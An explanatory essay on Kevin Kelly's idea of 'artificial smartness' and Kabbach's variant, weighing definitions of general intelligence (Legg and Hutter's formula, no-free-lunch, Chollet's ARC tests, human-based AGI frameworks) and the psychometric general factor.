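# Artificial smartness: focused, measurable machine competence as an alternative to general intelligence

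## What is artificial smartness?

In 2014, the American technology writer Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired*, proposed the term "artificial smartness" for machine competence that is focused on a task, measurable, and free to work in ways unlike human thinking. He thought people would want this kind of competence, and he meant the term to replace "artificial intelligence", which he thought gave people the wrong idea of what was coming. The term never caught on, and researchers mostly argue over the same ideas under other names, such as narrow AI and specialisation. The linguist Alexandre Kabbach has since given the term a second meaning that only partly overlaps with Kelly's.

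### Kelly's proposal

The phrase "artificial smartness" comes from a *Wired* article by Kevin Kelly, published on 27 October 2014. History of Information's *Three Breakthroughs that Finally Unleased AI on the World* reproduces the central passage. After visiting Watson, the IBM system that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, Kelly expected AI to become a cheap and rather dull utility, like electricity, that any business could buy and add to its products. He expected narrow software to do most of the commercial work, such as a program that translates any language into any other but does little else, or one that drives a car but cannot hold a conversation. Kelly forecast that within ten years, 99 percent of the AI people dealt with would be specialized in this way. By the end of that period, in 2024, general-purpose chatbots were already ordinary consumer products.

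Kelly also wrote that intelligence may be a liability if it means human introspection and self-consciousness. In his view, a self-driving car should attend to the road without dwelling on past arguments, and a medical Watson should never question its choice of degree. He suggested that companies might have to engineer consciousness out of their machines and would advertise their best services as "consciousness-free". He argued that we want artificial smartness instead, which is "focused, measurable, specific" and can also think in ways "completely different from human cognition".

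Kelly's example of nonhuman thinking is a cooking demonstration. For the South by Southwest festival in Texas in March 2014, IBM researchers loaded Watson with online recipes, government nutritional data and research on which compounds taste pleasant. The system generated new combinations of ingredients, and human chefs cooked them. One dish was a version of fish and chips with ceviche and fried plantains. Another, which Kelly ate at IBM's laboratory, was a Swiss/Thai asparagus quiche. He thought it unlikely that a person would have come up with either, but that is a guess about chefs based on a publicity event. The example is also hard to call "measurable", because there is no agreed way to score a recipe. The self-driving car is easier to measure, since its crashes can be counted, but it is a weaker example of nonhuman thinking. The virtue Kelly found in it is that it does not get distracted,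 which we also ask of human drivers.

Kelly gave one reason for replacing the word "intelligence" in a short blog note on the article, *How to Use Artificial Intelligence*: "because we don't want it conscious". In a later interview, Kelly said that the word comes with "a lot of baggage". Wladawsky-Berger, a technologist who discussed the article soon after it appeared, drew a comparison with engines: people need not expect software to imitate thought, just as they don't expect an electric motor to imitate muscle.

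This vision of AI always included a general-purpose element. The same *Wired* article predicted that network effects (a service improves as more people use it, which draws in more people) would leave two or three large, general-purpose AI providers. Specialized systems would presumably run on top of them.

Over the next three years Kelly increasingly emphasized how machine minds could differ from human ones. *Call Them Artificial Aliens* (Kelly, 2015), written in response to the website Edge's annual question, that year about machines that think, described human intelligence as a bundle of abilities in a small corner of the space of possible minds. We call it general only because it solves more kinds of problems than the other minds we have met. Kelly pointed to Facebook's ability to pick one face out of some 3 billion people online, far more than any human could remember. Kelly expected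 the most important machines to think "what we can't think", and suggested that physics may need them for questions such as quantum gravity. Kelly also expected people to find it hard to accept answers from an alien intelligence, as mathematicians' unease about computer proofs already suggested.

In a 2016 TED talk, *How AI Can Bring On a Second Industrial Revolution*, Kelly compared intelligence to a symphony on many instruments and not, as is usual, to a single note growing louder. A calculator is already better than its owner at arithmetic, a GPS unit at navigation and a search engine at long-term memory. He again used the example of a self-driving car, which he said was not worrying about the stove, "just driving". But he also applied the term "artificial smartness" to a Google system that had taught itself to play video games, which is a broader competence than a calculator's.

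Kelly (2017) made the fullest case in an essay of 25 April that year, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on The Technium, his blog. It was an attack on the belief that a superhuman AI would soon take over, and it set out five "heresies":

1. Intelligence is not a single dimension, from which Kelly infers that "smarter than humans" means nothing.
2. Humans do not have general-purpose minds, and AIs will not have them either.
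3. Cost will limit the emulation of human thinking in other materials.
4. The dimensions of intelligence are not infinite.
5. Intelligence is only one factor in progress.

Kelly supports the first heresy by arguing that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. Squirrels remember the locations of several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but are unintelligent in other ways. For the second, he cites the engineering maxim that you cannot optimise every dimension at once, so a do-everything mind, like a Swiss army knife, will do each thing less well than a tool made for it. The third starts from the Church–Turing thesis, which Kelly takes to mean that all computers above a certain threshold are equivalent if they have unlimited memory and time, which real machines lack. He therefore predicts that thinking on silicon will, in practice, be unlike thinking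 in brain tissue, but he cites no experiment. The last two heresies, about how far intelligence can grow and how much it could achieve without slow physical experiments, are more relevant to fears of superintelligence than to smartness.

A commentator at The New Atlantis who generally does not admire Kelly's futurism praised the essay for correcting people who treat intelligence as one bounded thing. Kelly admitted at the end of the essay that he could be wrong and that someone might yet find a universal metric for intelligence.

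Kelly has kept most of this position as the technology has changed. In *Artificial Intelligences, So Far* (The Technium, 2025), written in November 2024, he expected "dominant consumer models" alongside hundreds of specialised kinds of AI, none of them thinking like a human. By February 2026, in *Three Modes of Cognition*, also in The Technium, he held that language models greatly exceed people in book knowledge but lag behind them in physical common sense and in learning on the job. In an essay of November 2026, posted just before *Slop Style*, he assumes that everybody has a "magic genie" of an assistant for any chore, which will still send work to other genies that do some things better or differently. The general assistant is now central to his account, but he still sees the value of AI in specialisation and difference.

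### Some distinctions

A specialised system is one built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks. The standard examples, given in O'Reilly's *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, are IBM's chess computer Deep Blue and quiz machine Watson, which cannot play Go, and Google's Go program AlphaGo, which cannot play chess or *Jeopardy!* even at a basic level. A general-purpose model is a single trained model that performs many different tasks. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are the main example. The writer Robin Sloan, quoted in Willison (2026), sees this difference as the dividing line in the field's history, because every landmark system up to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, had a particular purpose, while language models turned out not to be confined to theirs.

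Sloan concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arrived, but whether that follows depends on the definition. RealClearBooks' *A Conflict of AI Visions* (2026) defines AGI as programs that match or exceed people at most economically valuable tasks. Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and others use a stricter common definition, an AI that can do everything a human can, in a paper whose abstract appears in New Savanna's *The intelligent AI-based instruments of the future* (2026). They also question whether humans are general. A model could meet the first definition and fail the second. Being general-purpose is a weaker standard than either, since a model can attempt a thousand tasks and be mediocre at most of them.

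Performance is what a system did on a given occasion, and capability is what it can do under suitable conditions. When Kelly typed in the symptoms of an illness he had once caught in India, Watson ranked the right parasite first, but that is little evidence of how it would do with the next thousand patients. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives a philosophical definition in which a system has the capability to do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Failing a test therefore does not prove that the capability is missing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a language model that cannot answer in the format a psychological test requires, yet may show the ability in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. Success can also mislead. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) finds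 that a higher score may reflect success on a wider range of problems without showing competence across the whole family of problems.

Competence at a task is also different from consciousness, or having experiences, but Kelly's 2014 passage conflates the two. Esposito argues in *Beyond Artificial Intelligence* that systems like ChatGPT take part in communication without understanding any of the content. If something like that is right, a system can be very broadly competent without having experiences. Kelly later allowed for this in his 2017 essay, which lists possible minds, including a general problem-solver without self-awareness and a self-aware mind that cannot solve problems in general. If so, wanting machines that are not conscious is no reason to prefer specialists, because a general-purpose model could be "consciousness-free" too.

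### Kabbach's smartness

Kabbach (2024), in *Language against Communication*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Geneva, also uses the phrase "artificial smartness", but starts from Alan Turing's 1950 paper. Turing proposed that a machine should count as intelligent if a questioner, conversing by text, could not tell it from a person. Kabbach takes intelligence in this sense to be an ability to think that one has "by virtue of being human", so, like being human, it does not come in degrees. Smartness, by contrast, is "a normative ideal of correct and exceptional human behavior", a standard against which we can rank people and machines. Kabbach points out that IQ tests therefore measure smartness, since each question has a correct answer and nobody should be expected to get them all right.

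Kabbach uses spelling as the example in both the thesis and a February 2024 conference talk, *From human intelligence to artificial smartness*. A community has a norm for spelling, which everyone who writes tries to follow but even the best speller sometimes breaks. Kabbach therefore considers perfect spelling smart, and imperfect spelling intelligent because it is human. To pass for a person, a machine has to make the mistakes people make. Turing recognised this and imagined a machine that would deliberately make errors in arithmetic. But hardly anyone who buys software wants it to misspell. Kabbach concludes that commercial uses have replaced the study of artificial intelligence with the production of artificial smartness, that the two projects are irreconcilable, and that models like ChatGPT cannot be expected ever to pass Turing's test.

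That last prediction failed within months. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had questioners chat for five minutes with a person and a machine side by side and then say which was the person. The questioners chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real human 73 percent of the time. The way it passed fits Kabbach's argument fairly well, though. The researchers had told it to play a slangy, introverted 19-year-old, to leave out full stops and apostrophes, and not to pretend to wide knowledge. Without that persona, its rate fell to 36 percent. Questioners were also among the most accurate when they judged by what the witness didn't know. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) adds that such results cover only short text conversations judged by strangers. Even so, "irreconcilable" looks too strong. A page of instructions was enough to make a model that spells perfectly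 pass for a careless teenager, so smartness in Kabbach's sense seems to depend heavily on what people ask a model to do.

Kelly and Kabbach agree that useful machine competence differs from human intelligence, and that its makers want it to. Kelly's undistracted car and Kabbach's perfect speller are similar examples. But their ideas of smartness differ in other cases. For Kabbach, ChatGPT is clearly smart when it writes a faultless letter, but it is a general-purpose model, the sort of thing Kelly was contrasting smartness with. Kelly considers Watson's asparagus quiche smart because no chef would have thought of it, but it doesn't obviously fit Kabbach's definition, because there is no standard of correctness for a quiche. Kabbach also treats smartness as an ideal of *human* behaviour and ranks people and machines by it, which is very like the ladder Kelly rejects. Kelly welcomes smart machines,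 whereas Kabbach, in the abstract of *From human intelligence to artificial smartness*, regards them as a diversion from understanding people, driven by what industry will pay for.

### Four claims

Kelly presents artificial smartness as one idea, but it contains at least four, and each could be true while the others are false:

1. Ability has many dimensions.
2. Specialists outperform generalists.
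3. Machines think differently from people.
4. The difference is an asset.

The 2017 essay wrongly treats the claim that abilities are separate as though it implied that no single machine can be best at all of them. Arithmetic, navigation and memory might be entirely separate abilities, and one machine might still be the best in the world at each if its makers had enough data and computing power. A trade-off, in which improving one ability makes another worse, would rule this out, but whether such a trade-off exists depends on how machines learn. Conversely, even if one underlying quantity explained most differences in ability, a system that spent all of its training on chess might still beat an equally able system that had divided its time.

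The claim that machines think differently concerns how they reach an answer, not how many kinds of answer they can reach. A general-purpose model may work in ways very foreign to us, and a narrow one may copy us closely, as did the medical programs of the 1970s and 1980s, whose builders wrote down the rules that doctors said they followed. Conversation cannot show whether a machine thinks as people do, since GPT-4.5 could pass for a teenager regardless of how it worked internally.

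As for the fourth claim, difference by itself is neither good nor bad. Kelly's examples mix two benefits. The car is valuable because it does a human job without a human weakness, and a better human driver would provide the same benefit. The machine that helps with quantum gravity is valuable because it produces ideas people could not have had, which is a much bolder promise. An alien way of thinking could also produce errors that no person would make or think to look for.

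Kelly also describes artificial smartness as measurable, which is a requirement on all four claims rather than a fifth claim. In 2014 he defined smartness as measurable, but in 2017 he wrote that "we don't have good metrics for smartness". He probably meant that we can score a system on one task but have no way to score a whole mind. Yet he also asserted in the 2017 essay that AIs are not getting twice as smart every three years, or even every ten, which nobody can establish without a metric. To test the first claim, researchers need scores for the same systems on many different tasks. To test the second, they need a common task and some agreement on what counts as a fair budget for each side. To test the third, they need to compare methods, or at least patterns of error, because two systems with equal scores may have reached them in different ways. To test the fourth, they need to count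 strange mistakes as well as strange ideas.

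## Can general intelligence be defined without using people as the standard?

General intelligence can be defined without using people as the standard, at least in theory. In 2007 two computer scientists published a formula for it that doesn't mention people. But nobody can compute the formula, and its rankings depend on how much weight each task gets. Definitions that researchers can test usually rely on human abilities to determine which tasks count. Even so, Kelly's conclusion that "smarter than humans" means nothing doesn't follow, because one system can be better than another at every task that counts.

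### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from an informal definition: intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that acts, such as a program, an animal or a person. An environment is anything that responds to those actions with an observation and a numerical reward. Chess fits this description, with a reward for winning, and so does guessing coin tosses for money. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as it can. The formula for an agent's universal intelligence is:

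$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent: a rule that takes the whole history of observations, rewards and actions so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- $\mu$ is an environment: a rule that takes the same history and gives probabilities for the next observation and reward.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$. Legg and Hutter admit only environments where this total cannot exceed 1.
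- $E$ is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros have low complexity, because a short loop can print them. A trillion coin flips almost certainly have high complexity.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
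- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's score, the weighted sum of its expected rewards over every environment in $E$.

Legg and Hutter cannot weight all environments equally because their sum covers infinitely many of them. They favour simple ones because they consider Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the data, to be part of intelligence. After 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10, even though a more complicated polynomial fits the same numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. Nothing guarantees that the environments we care about are simple.

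Deep Blue gets a very low score because chess is one fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well, and usually repeats the best one, would score higher because it could learn a little in almost every environment.

Legg and Hutter don't know how a person would score on their measure. People can spot simple patterns, but much of the brain is specialised for human senses, so some learning algorithms might do better. An essay on the blog The Intrinsic Perspective, first published in July 2017, claims that every human would score low because we are bad at most possible problems, such as finding two matching pixels on a television screen. But the essay counts all problems equally, while the measure gives most of the weight to simple environments, and Legg and Hutter expect people to do well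 in the very simplest.

The formula defines intelligence but cannot be used directly as a test, because no program can calculate $K$ for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggest approximating the score by testing the agent in randomly generated environments.

The weights are a more serious problem for anyone who wants a neutral standard. The length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in, or, in the theory's terms, on the choice of reference machine. Suppose that two systems collect these rewards in two environments:

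| | Coin game | Chess |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| System B | 0.4 | 0.8 |

In one language, the coin game might take 2 bits to describe and chess 4 (real programs would be far longer), which gives weights of 1/4 and 1/16. System A then scores 0.9/4 + 0.2/16 ≈ 0.24 and System B scores 0.4/4 + 0.8/16 = 0.15, so A is more intelligent by this measure. In another language, which has the rules of chess built in as a single command, chess might take 2 bits and the coin game 4. A's score falls to about 0.11 and B's rises to about 0.23, so B is now more intelligent by the same measure, although neither system has changed.

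Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the reference machine can change the ranking. Translating a program from one machine's language to another's adds at most a fixed number of bits, but even ten bits could change a weight by a factor of 1,024. They expect the choice to matter little for highly intelligent machines if the reference machine is simple, but admit that nobody has found an elegant solution. Someone still has to choose the reference machine, even though the formula itself doesn't refer to people.

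### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem, due to David Wolpert and William Macready, shows that every algorithm performs equally well on average when all possible problems are given the same weight, a choice that seems fair.

For example, suppose a program is given two binary digits and has to guess the third. There are eight possible three-digit strings. For every string on which the program guesses correctly, there is another with the same first two digits but a different third, so the same guess is wrong. Any rule therefore guesses correctly on exactly four of the eight strings.

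The Intrinsic Perspective uses the theorem to support Kelly's case against superhuman AI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a 2026 paper by Goldfeder, Wyder, the computer scientist Yann LeCun and colleagues, uses it to argue that truly general intelligence is not feasible.

The real world probably doesn't meet the theorem's assumption. *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who points out that our universe is itself a specialised environment because it has particular laws of physics. The tasks in it are nothing like a uniform sample of all possible tasks. The paper also quotes work by the physicist Max Tegmark and colleagues, who attribute the success of neural networks partly to regularities in natural data, such as symmetry and locality. If the past helps predict the future, a program that learns from it will beat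 one that doesn't on a great many tasks.

The Intrinsic Perspective concedes that the theorem ignores how likely each problem is, and relies instead on a looser "principle". No organism could be the fittest in every environment on Earth, since it would have to outbreed bacteria and outhunt orcas, and by analogy no mind could be best at everything. This is plausible as a claim about perfection, but as a reader replied under the essay, it doesn't stop humans from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, and there may be a lot of room for minds to improve beyond humans before trade-offs limit them.

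Goldfeder and colleagues argue that finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each, so they list Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible. I don't think the argument works against that definition, because it ignores the weights the definition gives to different tasks.

Those weights add up to no more than 1, so a finite number of environments account for nearly all of the total. A system could score very well by succeeding in those environments while failing in almost all the others.

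An AI that contains many algorithms and chooses one for each problem would still be subject to the theorem, although Yampolskiy suggests it could escape. Choosing is also an algorithm, and in the three-digit game it would still get four out of eight. Such a system might do very well in practice, but only because real problems have patterns that help it choose.

### Chollet's measure and the ARC tests

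In 2019 Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than how many it already has. The measure accounts for the system's priors (the knowledge built into it), its experience, and how much the new task differs from what it has encountered before. If two programs play chess equally well, but one needed a hundred practice games and the other ten million, the first is more intelligent, other things being equal. Deep Blue would score low on this measure because its engineers supplied its skill.

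Chollet's definition still uses people as the standard. In the passages that Yampolskiy quotes, Chollet deliberately takes human cognition as the frame of reference and calls the result general only "in a limited sense". The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests based on Chollet's ideas, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

The first two tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consist of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, puts the solver into small turn-based games without explaining the rules or the goal. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the organisers score each level by dividing the number of actions a person needed by the number the system needed, then squaring the result, with a maximum of 1. The person is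 the second-best of ten first-time players. A system that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 therefore gets 1 percent.

Every leading model scored below 1 percent when ARC-AGI-3 launched. By July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard set-up and 99.9 percent with an adapter that preserves its reasoning between requests. The model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels.

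The latest results came out on 4 December 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter and 70.3 percent without it. Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard set-up, with 81.2 percent. On ARC-AGI-2, the winning competition entry scored 91.25 percent, up from 24 percent a year earlier. The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether systems can produce new ideas.

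So the best systems can now learn unfamiliar games in about as few moves as people. That is a large part of what Chollet wanted to measure, but it leaves out experience. The ARC-AGI-3 score is based on moves within the game and doesn't account for the model's training, which could include thousands of similar games. The Decoder's July article gives some reason to worry about this. Opus 5 beat its predecessor by much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. This evidence comes from one model on one benchmark, and later models have more than doubled Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3.

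### Definitions based on people

Other researchers openly use people as the standard. In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. That standard at least refers to something that exists, and it is more useful than a sum over all computable environments for judging whether a machine could replace an office worker.

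*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, argues that existing efforts, including those of Hendrycks and Chollet, do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. Shane Legg, who co-wrote the framework, also co-wrote the 2007 formula that defines intelligence without reference to people.

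The framework divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. For each faculty, testers would give a wide range of unpublished tasks to the system and, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. They would then report the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty.

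The result is a profile of ten scores, so nobody has to decide how much memory counts relative to social cognition. Testers still have to weight the tasks within each faculty, because they combine several into one score. Burnell and colleagues mention simple aggregation and more sophisticated statistical models but don't choose between them. The profiles they show are of hypothetical systems, so we don't yet know from the framework how any real model compares.

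Requiring a system to score above the human median on all ten faculties also sets a higher bar than it seems to. Burnell and colleagues write that such a system matches the abilities of at least half the sample, which is true of each faculty taken separately. But most people are probably below the median on at least one faculty. If the faculties were independent, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all ten. Human abilities tend to correlate, so the real figure would be higher, but a system could easily miss this target while being as capable as a typical adult.

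In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) ask why the standard is humans and not apes, which presumably also have general intelligence even though they do poorly at human tasks such as spelling. They also object that the human standard shifts, since people considered chess mastery a pinnacle of human intellect until computers achieved it.

### Are people general?

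Goldfeder and colleagues raise a more basic objection to the human standard, which is that people are specialists. Evolution made us good at the tasks that mattered for survival, and we mistake these for all the tasks there are. Walking feels easy to us and chess feels hard, but for computers it is the other way around. They even deny that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is objectively good at chess, since an ordinary computer can run a program that plays far better. This example is weaker than they suggest, because being good at chess is always relative to some other player, and comparing Carlsen with computers is no more objective than comparing him with people.

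LeCun gives a better example, which Yampolskiy quotes. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon cut these fibres in a baby and reconnected them in a random but fixed order. The same information would reach the brain, but LeCun is confident that the child would never learn to see as well as other people do, because the visual cortex relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the image. Nobody has run this experiment. Scrambling the pixels in the same way would not affect a simple neural network that connects every pixel to every unit, because its design doesn't depend on which pixels are neighbours.

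Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had already objected in 2025 that this line of argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, the two men hold that the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

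Both sides choose a sense of "general" that makes their conclusion easy to reach. A 1980s home computer with unlimited time and memory could also compute anything computable, so Hassabis's sense doesn't pick out anything special about brains. Every finite machine can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, so LeCun's sense doesn't distinguish a person from Deep Blue. The useful difference between a person and Deep Blue is one of degree. Garry Kasparov, whom Deep Blue beat, would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would need its engineers to modify it.

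Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a definition of AGI should be feasible, consistent and assessable, and they test existing definitions against these requirements. They fault Hendrycks and Chollet for inconsistency, because both use "general" for something limited to human abilities. They fault OpenAI's definition, systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, because testers would need an ever-growing set of tasks to check it. The charge of inconsistency is mostly about the word "general", as they partly admit, but they argue that a word matters when it names the goal of a whole field.

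One proposed alternative, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", is intelligence that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that we can do, and can also fill in gaps where we have no ability. It would be measured by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. This definition is an improvement because it does not treat human ability as a ceiling. But it still refers to humans, and somebody has to decide what counts as "important" before anyone can choose the tasks.

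### Is AGI already here?

In February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in a *Nature* commentary that some artificial systems already have general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises the piece and collects philosophers' responses. Chen and colleagues use a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary but think it is clear that people have general intelligence and pocket calculators don't. They argue that we judge other people by their behaviour alone, and that by this standard current language models do better than many individuals whom we credit with general intelligence.

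Chen and colleagues set aside the view that even humans lack general intelligence because they consider it too far removed from most discussion of AI. They therefore don't answer Goldfeder and colleagues, and both groups could be right about AI systems while disagreeing about what "general intelligence" means.

Some replies are harder to answer. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, notes that the commentary defines general intelligence by human tasks but dismisses the demand for a body as "anthropocentric bias". If the standard is what humans can do, controlling a body seems relevant, unless it doesn't count as cognitive. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to judging intelligence by behaviour at all. A large enough table of stored answers could in principle respond to any typed question as a person would, but nobody would call the table intelligent. When a person answers, we also know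 that a human brain produced the answers, and Maudlin thinks we are right to use that knowledge.

Maudlin's objection applies equally to Legg and Hutter, who say they do not care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside. Their position seems reasonable for someone choosing a tool, who would have little reason to complain about a lookup table that gave good answers to every new question. No such table could exist in practice, and a system that handles questions its makers never anticipated must be doing something other than looking up answers. But Maudlin is right that Legg and Hutter's definition is one of competence, and it will not satisfy someone who means more than that by "intelligence".

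### Does "smarter than humans" mean anything?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel come closest to Kelly's position. They define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but argue that any single number for it would be arbitrary. Someone could list the types of task, weight each one, test a system and score its intelligence at 3.56, but different weights that are about as plausible could give a very different score. A person who gives a lot of weight to vision or grasping objects will rank today's chatbots lower than a person who mostly cares about text.

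The toy case with the coin game and chess supports them, as does the no-free-lunch theorem, under which all algorithms tie when every problem is weighted equally. Kelly goes further in his first "heresy" and dismisses the phrase "smarter than humans" altogether.

Suppose intelligence has only two dimensions, book knowledge and physical common sense, each scored out of ten. A language model scores (9, 2), a person scores (5, 5) and some future machine scores (9, 9). The model ranks above the person if book knowledge gets more than 3/7 of the total weight, and below if it gets less. Kelly is right that there is no neutral way to say which of these two is smarter. But the future machine beats the person on both dimensions, so it ranks higher under any weights. It also matches the language model on book knowledge and beats it on common sense. "Smarter than the person" therefore has a clear meaning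 for this machine, even though intelligence has two dimensions.

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, makes the same point with baseball. A center fielder has to run, throw, hit accurately and hit with power. These are different skills, but every major league center fielder is vastly better at the job than the reply's author because they are better at all four. The reply adds that superintelligence could exist even if all five of Kelly's heresies were true, since it only has to outperform us and need not be humanlike or unlimited.

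A commenter on the reply fairly asked whether we know the component skills of intelligence as we know those of a center fielder. Who counts as smarter depends on which skills are listed. Each added skill gives the weaker party another chance to win at something, and with a long enough list, hardly anyone beats anyone else at everything. If being smarter requires being better at every skill, people are not smarter than squirrels, because squirrels are better at remembering where thousands of acorns are.

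Most of us would still say that we are smarter than squirrels, and I think for a good reason.

The squirrel ranks higher only if acorns get an absurd share of the weight. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for judgements like this when they say that chess machines are narrower than people by almost any plausible metric. A comparison can therefore be meaningful when every reasonable weighting gives the same result, even if no single weighting is correct. People still have to judge which weightings are reasonable, which is much easier than agreeing on exact numbers.

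This leaves Kelly with a narrower claim that is probably true. When a system is far ahead of us on some tasks and behind on others, the question of whether it is smarter than humans has no single answer, and it is better to ask which tasks it does better. According to the Princeton reply, this will likely last quite a while, with machines overtaking people in more and more dimensions and no single moment at which they become smarter. But the usual definition of superintelligence, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". This definition requires a list of domains but no weights for them, so Kelly's first heresy does not apply to it.

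## Do abilities rise together or separately?

Abilities mostly rise together in both people and language models. A person who does well on one mental test tends to do well on others, and a model that scores highly on one benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) tends to score highly on others. The pattern is stronger among models. It isn't enough to conclude that a single underlying ability is responsible, because several other causes would produce the same pattern. It also isn't enough to conclude that a model has the same strengths and weaknesses as a person.

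### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on different mental tests correlate positively. Someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than not to be above average at arithmetic, remembering digits and picturing shapes. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, put the average correlation between such tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Spearman proposed that a single hidden quantity, general intelligence or g, explained the pattern. The pattern fits poorly with Kelly's comparison of intelligence to a symphony of instruments, since people who are strong in one mental ability usually seem to be strong in the others too.

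To extract a general factor, a researcher starts with a table with a row for each person and a column for each test. The researcher rescales the columns to the same average and spread, then finds the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from person to person, which is called the first principal component. When tests correlate, people who score above average on one test usually score above average on the others, so adding the scores spreads people far apart and the first component captures a lot of the variation.

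There is a simple formula for the case in which $k$ tests all correlate with each other at $r$. Each rescaled test has a variance of 1, so the total is $k$. By symmetry, the first component weights every test equally, and its variance works out at $1+(k-1)r$. Its share of the total is therefore:

$$\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}$$

The percentage of variance explained by the first component means little unless we know how many tests were used. If five tests all correlate with each other at 0.73, the first component explains (1 + 4 × 0.73)/5, or 78 percent, of the variance, and the other four explain about 5 percent each. At 0.47, a typical correlation for humans, the first component of five tests would explain 58 percent. It would still explain 20 percent if the tests were uncorrelated.

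Factor analysis is a stricter version of the same idea. It treats each score as the general factor multiplied by a loading, which is how strongly the test reflects the factor, plus a remainder specific to that test. Only the shared part counts, so the general factor accounts for 73 percent in the example above, rather than 78. To decide how many factors to keep, researchers often use parallel analysis, which keeps only factors larger than those from a same-sized table of random numbers.

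The general factor in human test scores is very robust. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), the first component typically explains 40 to 60 percent of the variance, and general factors from independently designed sets of tests correlate at above 0.95.

### Why a general factor need not be a general ability

Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, a statistical summary of test scores, from psychological g, a real capacity that causes the scores. Spearman thought of the cause as a kind of mental energy, while the psychologist Arthur Jensen favoured the brain's speed or efficiency. According to at least three theories, the summary is valid but the scores have no single cause.

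Godfrey Thomson proposed the oldest of these theories, the sampling theory, in 1916. Suppose the mind consists of 100 small elements, each varying in strength from person to person independently of the others, and every test draws on a random 70 of them. Any two tests will then share about 49 elements, and their scores will correlate at about 49/70, or 0.7. A factor analysis of these scores would find a dominant general factor, although no element is more general than the rest.

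Mutualism, proposed by Han van der Maas and colleagues in 2006, is the theory that abilities begin separately and help each other grow. A child who reads well learns more words, which makes reading easier, and both make maths lessons easier to follow. Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway propose, in process overlap theory, that every test requires several mental processes at once and that nearly all tests require some of the same ones, such as control of attention. Poor attention would then lower a person's scores on both verbal and spatial tests, even if verbal and spatial skill are unrelated.

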